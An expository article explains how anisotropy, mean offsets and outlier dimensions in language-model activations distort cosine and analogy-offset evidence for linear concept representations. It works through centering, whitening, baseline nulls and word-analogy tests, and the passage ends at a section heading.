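# How Anisotropy and Outlier Dimensions Distort Geometric Evidence for Linear Concept Representation

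## What geometric evidence for linear concepts consists of

A language model represents each word of a text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with these vectors. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, often hold that concepts like "French" or "female" correspond to directions in the vector space. Part of the support for this idea is geometric. Vectors for related things point the same way, vectors for unrelated concepts meet at right angles, and the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Anisotropy, a term used loosely for several ways in which a model's vectors are unevenly spread around zero, makes this evidence less reliable. It can produce such angles when they do not reflect any concept, and it can hide angles that a better choice of coordinates would reveal.

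### From text to vectors

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to a token's vector, partly from the vectors of other tokens in the text, and adds it to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) compares four transformer models (the standard design for language models) in which each activation has 768 coordinates.

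A word has many vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) illustrates this with the text "October was cold". The first position belongs to the token "October" at every layer, but its vector differs from layer to layer, and every other "October" in a collection of texts has its own vectors. The vectors for one word form a cloud of points within the larger cloud formed by the vectors for all words.

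After the last layer the model has to turn an activation into a prediction. It uses the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the last activation after text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding vector of token $y$. The score of $y$ is the dot product of the two (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up), and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

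$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

Suppose the last activation is (2, 1), and the unembedding vectors for "queen" and "king" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 3 and 1, so "queen" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "king". For a given activation, this ratio depends only on the difference between the two unembedding vectors, which is (0, 2). Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

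### The hypothesis and its three kinds of evidence

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the linear representation hypothesis its modern wording, which is that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

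The claim that networks represent concepts linearly does not always mean the same thing across papers. The survey separates a strong version, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent only some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because it may not cover a feature that fails the test. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

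Evidence that a model represents a concept linearly comes in three kinds. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, $w\cdot h + b$, fitted to predict the concept. In a case that Lee and colleagues retell, probes on a small model trained on records of Othello games told black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at a middle layer. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

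Interventions test whether the model uses a direction. A researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes in the intended way. For example, when Templeton and colleagues strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began writing about the bridge.

Researchers gather geometric evidence by measuring how vectors that supposedly stand for words or concepts lie relative to one another, without fitting a probe or altering a run. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that none of the usual formulations of the hypothesis requires an inner product, the mathematical rule that defines angles and lengths. A cosine does require one, so anyone who relies on this evidence has also accepted an inner product, usually without mentioning it.

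### Cosines, right angles and parallel differences

The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ with $d$ coordinates is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{u_1v_1 + \dots + u_dv_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Length drops out, so (30, 40) in place of (3, 4) gives the same answer. The top of the fraction is a sum with one term per coordinate, and Timkey and van Schijndel use this to trace which coordinates a cosine comes from. Here each supplies half. A coordinate with very large values can supply nearly everything.

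Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1). Researchers take a right angle between two concept vectors as a sign that the concepts are independent. This is weak evidence in high dimensions, because a cosine near zero is the result to expect when there is no structure at all. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually orthogonal vectors, but, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $n$. Two directions drawn at random in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size ($1/\sqrt{768}$).

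Linear representation does not require concept vectors to be orthogonal. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the vector that writes a concept into the activation from the probe vector that reads it out. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1), so the two vectors are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) gives the reverse, so both concepts can be read out exactly. Each probe has to be orthogonal only to the other concept's vector.

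The remaining measurement compares differences. Subtracting "man" from "woman" should cancel whatever the two words share and leave the contrast between them. If gender is a direction, the same contrast should come out of other pairs, and the measure is

$$\cos(\text{woman}-\text{man},\ \text{queen}-\text{king})$$

If man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 3), king = (4, 1) and queen = (4.5, 3), then the difference vectors woman − man and queen − king are (0, 2) and (0.5, 2), with a cosine of 0.97. The four words nearly form a parallelogram.

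### Where zero is and how each axis is scaled

The cosine between two vectors measures their angle at the origin, so it can change when the origin moves. The vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92, but subtracting their mean, (5, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The cosine also depends on the relative scale of the axes. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but multiplying the first coordinate of both by three raises their cosine to 0.8.

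The first of these changes, a shift of the origin, does not affect difference vectors because it cancels in the subtraction, as Yao and colleagues note. Adding 10 to every coordinate of the four words above leaves the cosine at 0.97. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 instead changes the differences to (0, 2) and (5, 2), and their cosine falls to 0.37. Exactly parallel differences would have stayed parallel under any rescaling, but differences in real data are only approximately parallel, and how close they are to parallel depends on how the axes are scaled.

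Training does not settle the right zero or scale for the last activation and the unembedding, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows. If we replace every unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)+\beta$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $\beta$ any constant vector, and every last activation $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ to compensate, all of the model's probabilities stay the same, but the angles between concept vectors generally change.

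Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, changed the coordinates of a hidden layer in two small image classifiers and adjusted the following weights to compensate. On handwritten digits, the predictions were identical, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. The sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of only 0.72. In the network trained on photographs, cosines changed by 0.05 and the overlap was again 0.72.

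It is less clear how far this carries over to the middle of a language model. Yao and colleagues find that the answer depends on the part of the model. Query and key vectors determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Any change of coordinates in the queries can be offset by a matching change in the keys, so angles among these vectors depend on the particular weights, not on the function the model computes. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they don't rule out claims about angles there. Such claims can be meaningful, but they still depend on a choice of zero and scale that researchers should justify.

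### Three properties under one name

Papers define anisotropy differently. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines a cloud of vectors as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever its mean lies. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) instead requires every direction to be equally probable, so a cloud far from zero is not isotropic even if its variance is equal in every direction. The most common measure is the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. Rudman and colleagues object that it doesn't detect unequal variance, because it approaches 1 whenever the mean vector lies far from zero and is 0 for any cloud centred on zero, however stretched.

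The word covers three properties, and invented clouds with two coordinates can show each without the others.

A mean offset is the distance and direction from zero to the average activation. For example, the points (11, 11), (11, 9), (9, 11) and (9, 9) have a mean of (10, 10) and a variance of 1 in every direction, and neither coordinate is larger on average.

Unequal variance means that the cloud is longer in some directions than in others. This can happen even when every coordinate has the same variance. The points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to zero and have a variance of 5 in each coordinate, but their variance is 9 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 1 perpendicular to it.

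Then there are a few very large coordinates. Imagine many tokens whose second coordinate is 1 or −1, equally often. The first coordinate is 0, except that one token in 20,000 has +100 there and another one in 20,000 has −100. The average is zero and the variance is 1 in every direction, yet two kinds of token have a coordinate a hundred times larger than anything else in the cloud. This imitates a massive activation, an extremely large value at a fixed coordinate on a few particular tokens, often the first of the text. (Real ones are nearly constant, so they keep one sign and shift the average a little.)

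An outlier dimension, which some papers call a rogue dimension, is a coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than the others' for most tokens. It always creates a mean offset, as when its values all lie near 50, or unequal variance, as when they swing between −50 and 50. These distort cosine similarity differently, as Timkey and van Schijndel explain. A large, steady coordinate adds roughly the same amount to every cosine, so all pairs look similar, but the other coordinates still determine which pairs look most similar. A coordinate that swings widely can leave the average cosine near zero and still determine the ranking of pairs. Either kind is surprising in the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues list among the places where no coordinate has a reason to be special.

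### Centering, standardisation and whitening

Each of the usual remedies moves the origin, and two of them also change the scale. Centering subtracts the average vector $\mu$ from every vector, $x' = x - \mu$. This removes the mean offset and leaves all variances unchanged. Adler and colleagues centre before computing any of the geometric measures they report. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centering reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres in a small language model, Pythia-160m, from 0.362 to 0.002.

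Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation brings an outlier dimension down to the size of the others, but it can miss unequal variance along directions that are not aligned with the axes. For example, if a two-dimensional cloud has variance 9 along the diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it, both coordinates have standard deviation $\sqrt5$. Dividing by it shrinks the whole cloud equally, so the variance along the diagonal is still nine times the variance in the other direction.

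Whitening deals with the slant. It finds the principal directions of the cloud, meaning the perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the centered vectors vary most, next most and so on. It then divides by the standard deviation $s_i$ along each:

$$w_i = \frac{v_i\cdot(x-\mu)}{s_i}$$

The diagonal cloud becomes four points at equal distances from zero along two perpendicular axes, with a variance of 1 in every direction. A variant called ZCA whitening rotates the result back towards the original axes, which changes no angles. In practice, the division greatly enlarges directions with almost no variance, along with any noise in them. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) keeps only the top 256 of 768 principal directions, which hold 99.7% of the variance, and adds a small constant to each variance before taking the square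 root.

| | Centering | Standardisation | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | removes it | removes it | removes it |
| Outlier dimension with a large steady value | removes it | removes it | removes it |
| Outlier dimension with large swings | leaves it | removes it | removes it |
| Unequal variance at a slant to the axes | leaves it | can leave it | removes it |
| Extreme values on a few rare tokens | leaves them | can leave them | can leave them |

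In the bottom row, the invented cloud with the rare values of 100 already has an average of zero and equal variance, so all three operations leave it unchanged, including the values of 100. A researcher has to drop those tokens, or that coordinate, by hand.

Whitening removes the most anisotropy, but whitened angles are not necessarily the true ones. Cain describes whitening as one of many choices of coordinates that leave the network's function unchanged. It also gives directions in which activations barely vary as much weight as those in which they vary most. Park and colleagues instead use a "causal" inner product, meant to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles.

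## A worked example of the three distortions

We can calculate the size of each distortion for an invented cloud of vectors. Each vector has 1,000 coordinates, drawn independently from normal distributions with variance 1, so the total variance, $t$, is 1,000. Nothing in the cloud represents a concept, so any similarity between two vectors comes from chance, from where the cloud lies, or from how it is stretched.

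### A mean offset raises every cosine

Write $\mu$ for the average vector and $m$ for its squared length. Every vector is $\mu$ plus a deviation of its own, so two unrelated vectors are $x = \mu + e$ and $y = \mu + f$, with independent deviations $e$ and $f$. Their dot product is

$$x\cdot y = m + \mu\cdot e + \mu\cdot f + e\cdot f$$

The last three terms are positive as often as negative and average out to zero, which leaves $m$. The squared length of $x$ is $m + 2\mu\cdot e + \|e\|^2$, and its average is $m + t$. If vector lengths vary little, we can divide one average by the other:

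$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{m}{m+t}$$

Smith, Ortmann and colleagues derive this formula in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (2023) for vectors that record how drugs change cells, but it isn't specific to biology. If every coordinate of the invented cloud averages 2, then $m$ is 4,000 and two unrelated vectors have a typical cosine of 4,000/5,000, or 0.8.

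Adding coordinates does not help, because $m$ and $t$ grow together. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) drew 500 random vectors at a time from several distributions, in up to 10,000 coordinates. When all the values were positive, the average cosine settled well above zero and stayed there. One of these distributions was a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with mean and variance 3, for which the formula gives 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 in any number of dimensions. Standardisation brought the average cosine of every distribution close to zero.

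A single coordinate can have the same effect. If 999 of the 1,000 coordinates again average zero and the other equals 100 in every vector, then $m$ is 10,000, $t$ is still about 1,000, and the typical cosine is 0.91. Real language models have coordinates much like this one.

The offset also compresses real differences. Suppose the deviations $e$ and $f$ have a cosine $c$ of their own, which is the cosine we would measure after centering. Before centering, the measured value is roughly

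$$\frac{m + t\,c}{m + t}$$

With $m$ = 4,000 this is 0.8 + 0.2$c$, so two vectors with exactly opposite deviations still have a cosine of 0.6. In the cloud with the coordinate at 100, the full range of $c$ from −1 to 1 gives cosines only between 0.82 and 1. A reported cosine of 0.9 may therefore come from two closely related vectors or two unrelated ones, and telling these cases apart requires the background value for the same model and layer.

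### Unequal variance widens the range of chance

Centering brings the expected cosine of unrelated vectors to zero, but individual pairs still scatter around it. The dot product of two deviations is a sum with one term per coordinate, $e_if_i$. Each term averages zero and has variance $\sigma_i^2\times\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of coordinate $i$. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and dividing by the squared typical length gives

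$$\text{variance of the cosine} \approx \frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}$$

(If the cloud isn't aligned with the axes, the $\sigma_i^2$ are the variances along its principal directions.) This fraction is one over the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a cloud effectively varies in. The participation ratio is exactly $D$ if $D$ directions share the variance equally and the others have none. The typical size of a chance cosine is therefore one over the square root of the participation ratio.

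With equal variances, the participation ratio is 1,000 and the spread of the cosines is 0.03, close to the earlier figure for random directions in 768 dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses this baseline for random vectors, and Lopez Fune's simulations support it for data with equal variances.

If ten of the 1,000 coordinates instead have a variance of 100, the total variance rises to 1,990, the sum of the squared variances rises to 100,990, and the participation ratio falls to 1,990²/100,990, or about 39. The spread grows fivefold to 0.16, even though the other 990 coordinates are unchanged.

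Suppose a researcher measures a cosine of 0.2 between two concept vectors. In the cloud with equal variances, this is more than six standard deviations from zero, and two unrelated vectors would almost never have a cosine that large by chance. In the stretched cloud, it is 1.25 standard deviations from zero, and about one unrelated pair in five is at least that far away.

These calculations assume that vector lengths vary little. For normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared length, divided by its mean, is $\sqrt{2/\text{participation ratio}}$, which is 4% for the cloud with equal variances and 23% for the stretched one. The approximation is still fairly accurate for the stretched cloud, where a more exact calculation gives a spread of 0.15 instead of 0.16. It is less accurate for the spread of an *uncentered* cloud. For $m$ = 4,000 and $t$ = 1,000, Smith and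 colleagues' formula for that case gives 0.019, but the correct value is about 0.009. A vector that lies further than usual along $\mu$ has larger dot products and is also longer, so dividing by its length cancels part of the fluctuation that the formula counts.

The participation ratio has a problem of its own, which is that small samples understate it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with $P$ sampled inputs and every coordinate recorded,

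$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}$$

(Recording only some of the coordinates, as in brain recordings, adds another term.) With 200 vectors, the cloud with equal variances would appear to have a participation ratio of 167 instead of 1,000, and the predicted spread of cosines would be 0.08 instead of 0.03. The stretched cloud's participation ratio would change less, from 39 to 33. A researcher with a small sample will therefore be too likely to attribute a real similarity to chance. Chun and colleagues propose a correction that excludes from the averages every product in which the same input or the same coordinate appears twice.

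### What cancels in a difference

Subtracting two vectors removes any shift of the origin, as it did for the four words earlier, so the mean, including the coordinate fixed at 100, disappears from $x - y = e - f$. Difference vectors are therefore safer evidence than raw cosines when the only problem is a mean offset.

Taking differences does not remove unequal variance. The difference of two unrelated vectors has twice the variance of one vector along every direction, so the participation ratio and the spread of the cosines stay the same. In the stretched cloud, the cosine between "woman − man" and "queen − king" would often reach 0.2 if the four words were random vectors.

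Subtraction also keeps any shift that both pairs share, whatever its cause. Suppose that the second word of each pair is rarer than the first, and that rarity adds the same vector $s$ to an activation. Both differences then contain $s$, and their expected cosine is

$$\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + 2t}$$

In the cloud with equal variances, a shift with squared length 500 gives 0.2 and one with squared length 2,000 gives 0.5. A real gender shift of the same length would give the same numbers. To tell the two apart, a test can use pairs in which the female word is rarer half the time and more common the other half. The rarity shift then no longer adds up across pairs, while a gender shift still does.

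Using the same word in two differences has a similar effect. The differences "woman − man" and "girl − man" both subtract the deviation of "man". Even if all three words were random vectors, the dot product of the two differences would average $t$ and their squared lengths would average $2t$, so the cosine expected by chance is 0.5.

Scaling vectors to length 1 *before* subtracting keeps the mean from fully cancelling, because it divides $\mu$ by a different number in each vector. The difference then contains $\mu$ times $(1/\|x\| - 1/\|y\|)$. For example, if one pair goes from (5, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 0) and another from (5, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 5), the raw differences are (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), which are orthogonal. After scaling, the differences are (−0.29, 0.71, 0) and (−0.29, 0, 0.71), with a cosine of 0.15. In the 1,000-coordinate cloud with $m$ = 4,000, lengths differ by only about 1%, so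 very little of $\mu$ remains. The effect matters when the words on one side of the comparison have systematically longer vectors than those on the other.

### Averaging over tokens raises the cosine

To compare whole sentences, researchers often average the activations of all their tokens, which is called mean pooling, and take the cosine of the two averages. Averaging $n$ independent tokens leaves the mean where it is and divides the variance by $n$, so the expected cosine of two unrelated texts becomes

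$$\frac{m}{m + t/n}$$

If $m$ is a quarter of $t$ (for example, 250 and 1,000), single tokens have a typical cosine of 0.2. The typical cosine rises to 0.5 for averages over four tokens and 0.8 for averages over sixteen, although the texts are no more alike. A one-token text and a sixteen-token text would have a typical cosine of 0.4.

Tokens from a real text are not independent because they share a topic, and the part of the deviation that comes from the topic does not shrink with averaging. The comparison is meant to measure that part, and the formula gives the similarity to expect without it. Centering on the mean of all tokens removes the problem, because unrelated averages then have an expected cosine of zero at every length. The spread of the cosine doesn't change with length either, since averaging shrinks all directions by the same factor and so does not change the participation ratio.

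Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, argue that this effect undermines evidence from mean-pooled cosines both that multilingual models work internally in something close to English and that models trained on code represent other programming languages close to Python. The same content takes different numbers of tokens in different languages, so these cosines compare averages over texts of different lengths. The criticism does not apply to the best-known work on the English claim, which relies mainly on decoding a model's middle layers into words.

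Their first test uses no model. They generated 200 pairs of random sequences of 4,096-dimensional vectors, with nothing in common except a mean of length 10. One sequence in each pair had 100 vectors and the other had between 100 and about 330. The formula predicts that the cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.79 as the second sequence gets longer, and they report that the measured values followed this prediction.

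They then ran 164 programming problems, with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, through four code models. For each problem they computed a "Python proximity", which is how much more similar the other languages were to Python than to one another. The ratio of the shorter token count to the longer one explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this score, depending on the model. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of common tokens raised that by at most one percentage point. In Mistral-7B, a general language model, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for 442 English–French sentence pairs and 33% for 428 English–German pairs.

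As an alternative, they propose centered kernel alignment (CKA), which does not average over tokens. For each text, it makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of tokens that occur in both texts. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is high when tokens that are similar in one text are also similar in the other. On the same problems in CodeLlama-7B, the explained variance fell from 72% to 13% with CKA, and the effect of the length ratio changed from positive to negative. In Mistral-7B, the ratio explained less than 1%.

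The experiments make a good case that length matters, but they do not support Mitra and Kumar's conclusion that Python's short token counts inflate its similarity to the other languages. Under their formula, shorter texts have lower cosines with everything, so the length effect should make Python look less central than it is. The positive coefficient fits this reading, since Python proximity was highest where the lengths were closest to equal.

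Their CKA values also need a baseline. They interpret a value of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral-7B as a sign that the model represents the two languages in nearly the same way. But unrelated random vectors with 4,096 coordinates of equal variance have a CKA of about 0.98 when the texts share 100 tokens, and above 0.999 when they share three, the minimum the study required. In so many dimensions the vectors are all nearly orthogonal to one another, so the two similarity matrices look alike whatever the texts are. Real activations vary in fewer effective directions, which lowers the chance level, but only a comparison with unrelated texts could establish by how much. The printed formula also omits CKA's centering step, and without it a mean offset pushes the value towards 1 as well.

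### Building a fair null

A null is the result we would expect if the claimed structure were absent. The formulas above give one when the mean and variances are known and the vectors are independent. With real activations, it is usually better to build the null from the data.

The simplest way to judge a cosine is to compare it with the cosines of many random word pairs from the same model and layer, measured in exactly the same way. Smith and colleagues describe the equivalent for drugs, where a researcher checks whether an unknown compound resembles a known class by comparing the cosines with those in a large background collection. The threshold might be the cosine that only the top 1% of random pairs exceed. After centering, this would be about 0.07 in the cloud with equal variances and about 0.35 in the stretched cloud. This method doesn't require estimating a participation ratio, and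 the background cosines already include the effect of any remaining offset.

Estimating the upper tail of the background cosine distribution takes many pairs, as *Gamma Mixture Modeling for Cosine Similarity in Small Language Models* (2025) points out. On average, only one of 1,000 random pairs lies beyond the 99.9th percentile, so a sample of that size gives a very poor estimate of it. The paper instead fits a smooth curve to the cosines, which requires fewer pairs but is accurate only if the chosen curve fits the distribution well.

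Random pairs can also be too weak a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended requests. The original study had compared the answers with answers to different prompts, whose embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) have a median cosine of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold the original study used as a sign of convergence. The original study's own pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so part of the effect survived, but much of the apparent agreement came from answering the same question. The corresponding mistake for concept vectors would be to compare the similarity of "joy" and "delight"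 with that of two random nouns instead of two largely unrelated emotions.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, use shuffling to test whether the differences between paired words, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, are parallel because of the pairing. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, every step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the step from France to Beijing. They therefore keep the countries in place and reassign the capitals at random, which changes only the pairing, and measure how parallel the mismatched differences are. They do this 50 times for each relation and compute how often a cosine between the differences of true pairs exceeds one between the differences of shuffled pairs. The result is 0.5 if the pairing has no effect and 1 if the true pairs always have the higher cosine.

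The invented cloud shows why this is necessary. Suppose the shift between countries and capitals has a squared length of 2,000, and each country shares half of its variance with its own capital. Subtracting a country from its own capital cancels the shared half, so the expected cosine between two such offsets is 2,000/(2,000 + 1,000), or 0.67. In shuffled pairs the shared half does not cancel, and the expected cosine is 0.5. A researcher who compared 0.67 with zero would attribute to the relation "capital of" a similarity that comes mostly from the difference between the two classes of words.

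Shuffled labels serve the same purpose when a concept vector is the difference between two group averages, such as the average activation on happy texts minus the average on sad ones. Randomly mixing the two groups and recomputing the difference gives a vector that has no connection with happiness but contains the same kind of noise. A researcher has to process the shuffled vectors in the same way as the real ones. This includes subtracting the average of a small set of concept vectors, because the subtraction alone changes the cosines between them.

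Random directions are also a common control, and the usual way of drawing them gives all coordinates equal variance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two shifts in retrieval embeddings, one from irrelevant to relevant passages and the other from human-written to machine-written ones. It uses a threshold of three standard deviations and takes the variance of the cosine to be one over the number of coordinates, which gives a threshold of 0.09 in 1,000 coordinates. For the stretched cloud, three standard deviations would be nearly 0.5.

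Matching the size of the random vector is not enough to fix this. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) adds a vector to a model's activations and, as a control, adds a random vector of the same magnitude at each position. This rules out the explanation that any push of that size would have the same effect. But a random direction drawn with equal variance in every coordinate has on average only 1% of its squared length in the stretched cloud's ten high-variance coordinates, which hold about half of the cloud's variance. The control would therefore mostly push the activations in directions where they vary little.

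To draw a random direction with the data's own covariance, take the principal directions $v_i$ and the standard deviations $s_i$ along them, draw an independent bell-curve number $z_i$ for each, and add up:

$$r = \sum_i s_i z_i v_i$$

Subtracting one randomly chosen activation from another does nearly the same thing without further calculation, because the mean cancels and the covariance only doubles. The researcher can then scale the difference to the length the comparison needs.

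This null can be too strict. If a model uses one of its ten high-variance directions for a real concept, the random directions will also tend to align with that concept, and a real alignment with it will look like chance. Shuffling labels carries less of this risk when the labels are balanced within each topic and text length, because the researcher can then shuffle within those groups and keep the nuisance variation fixed.

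## Word vectors and the king and queen analogy

Parallel differences first drew wide attention in models much simpler than a transformer. A word-vector model learns one vector for each word, the same in every sentence, from the words that tend to appear near it. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took their vectors from the input weights of a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They reported that each relation between words has its own offset, so that "apples" minus "apple" is close to "cars" minus "car". In the best-known example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

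### The scoring rule

Write $a$ and $a^*$ for the first pair (man, woman) and $b$ for the third word (king). The missing word $b^*$ should lie at $b + a^* - a$. No word is likely to lie exactly there, so the answer is the word $x$ in the vocabulary with the highest cosine to that point:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_x\ \cos(x,\ b + a^* - a)$$

With the invented vectors used earlier, man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 3), king = (4, 1) and queen = (4.5, 3), the predicted point is (4, 3). Its cosine is 0.998 with "queen", 0.99 with "man", 0.92 with "king" and 0.82 with "woman", so "queen" ranks first by a narrow margin.

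The standard test set has 19,544 such questions on 14 relations. About half test facts (loosely, Athens is to Greece as Chicago is to Illinois), and the rest test grammar, such as the relation between "amazing" and "amazingly". ACL Wiki's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* lists a score of 55% on the factual questions for an early skip-gram model, which learns its vectors by predicting the words around each word. A random guess from a large vocabulary would almost never be right, so such scores looked like strong evidence that relations are directions.

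### Leaving the input words in

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, applied the rule literally to skip-gram vectors. The nearest word was $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%, so the answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" is usually "king". Most studies had avoided this by removing the three input words from the candidates. With those words removed, a correct answer no longer requires parallel offsets, though the exclusion seems fair, since no person would answer "king" either.

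Suppose "scream" is (10, 0, 0), "screaming" is (10, 0, 2), and the step from "debug" to "debugging" is (0, 2, 0). The step from "scream" to "screaming" is (0, 0, 2), which is at right angles to the "debug" step. Adding the "debug" step to "scream" gives the predicted point (10, 2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.98 with "scream" and 0.96 with "screaming". If the test excludes "scream" and all other words have lower cosines, it counts "screaming" as a success.

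Fournier and colleagues show where the score comes from by splitting the dot product between the predicted point and the right answer. With $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$,

$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b$$

Only the middle term measures whether the offsets are parallel. The first measures how similar the two words of the second pair are, and it accounts for the whole score in the "scream" example. The researchers computed the three terms for word2vec vectors trained on Google News, on 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The first term was the largest. The middle term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the first. They also cite a 2017 finding by Rogers, Drozd and Li that relations score better on the standard test when the words in each pair are more similar.

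Linzen measured how often analogy questions can be answered correctly without the offset. One baseline returns the nearest neighbour of $b$ and ignores the first pair. Another looks for a word close to both $a^*$ and $b$, ignoring $a$. In vectors trained with a window of five words on either side, the full method answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 24% for the first baseline and 31% for the second. With a window of two words, the full method scored 53% but the baselines only reached 11–12%, so the vectors on which the full method scored lowest provided the most evidence for consistent offsets. The evidence was weakest for the plural relation, where the nearest neighbour of the singular was the right answer 70% of the time and *subtracting* the offset instead of adding it still gave 45%.

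Another check is to reverse the questions. The offsets from "Chicago" to "Illinois" and from "Illinois" to "Chicago" differ only in sign, so a test of parallel offsets should give similar scores in both directions. When Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For US cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, though only one of a state's many cities counts as correct. Across relations, the changes in accuracy for the full method and the nearest-neighbour baseline had a correlation of 0.72.

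Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, tested GloVe vectors, which are built from counts of how often words occur together. On the same test set, the 300-coordinate vectors were 72% accurate with the input words excluded and 19% accurate with them allowed. The 50-coordinate vectors were 46% and 30% accurate. The vectors that scored highest under the usual method, which excludes the input words, therefore scored lowest when those words were allowed.

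Schluter attributes this to offsets that are so short that adding one hardly moves $b$. Fournier and colleagues disagree, because they find that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Their algebra points to a different cause. For vectors of length 1, the predicted point is closer to $b^*$ than to $b$ only if

$$o_a\cdot o_b > 1 - \cos(b, b^*)$$

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of $o_b$, so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. In word2vec, the average cosine between offsets was only about 0.3 even for the most regular group of relations. A cosine that low could still reflect a real regularity, but the literal test would not detect it, and success on the usual test can come from other things.

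### Removing the mean and the leading directions

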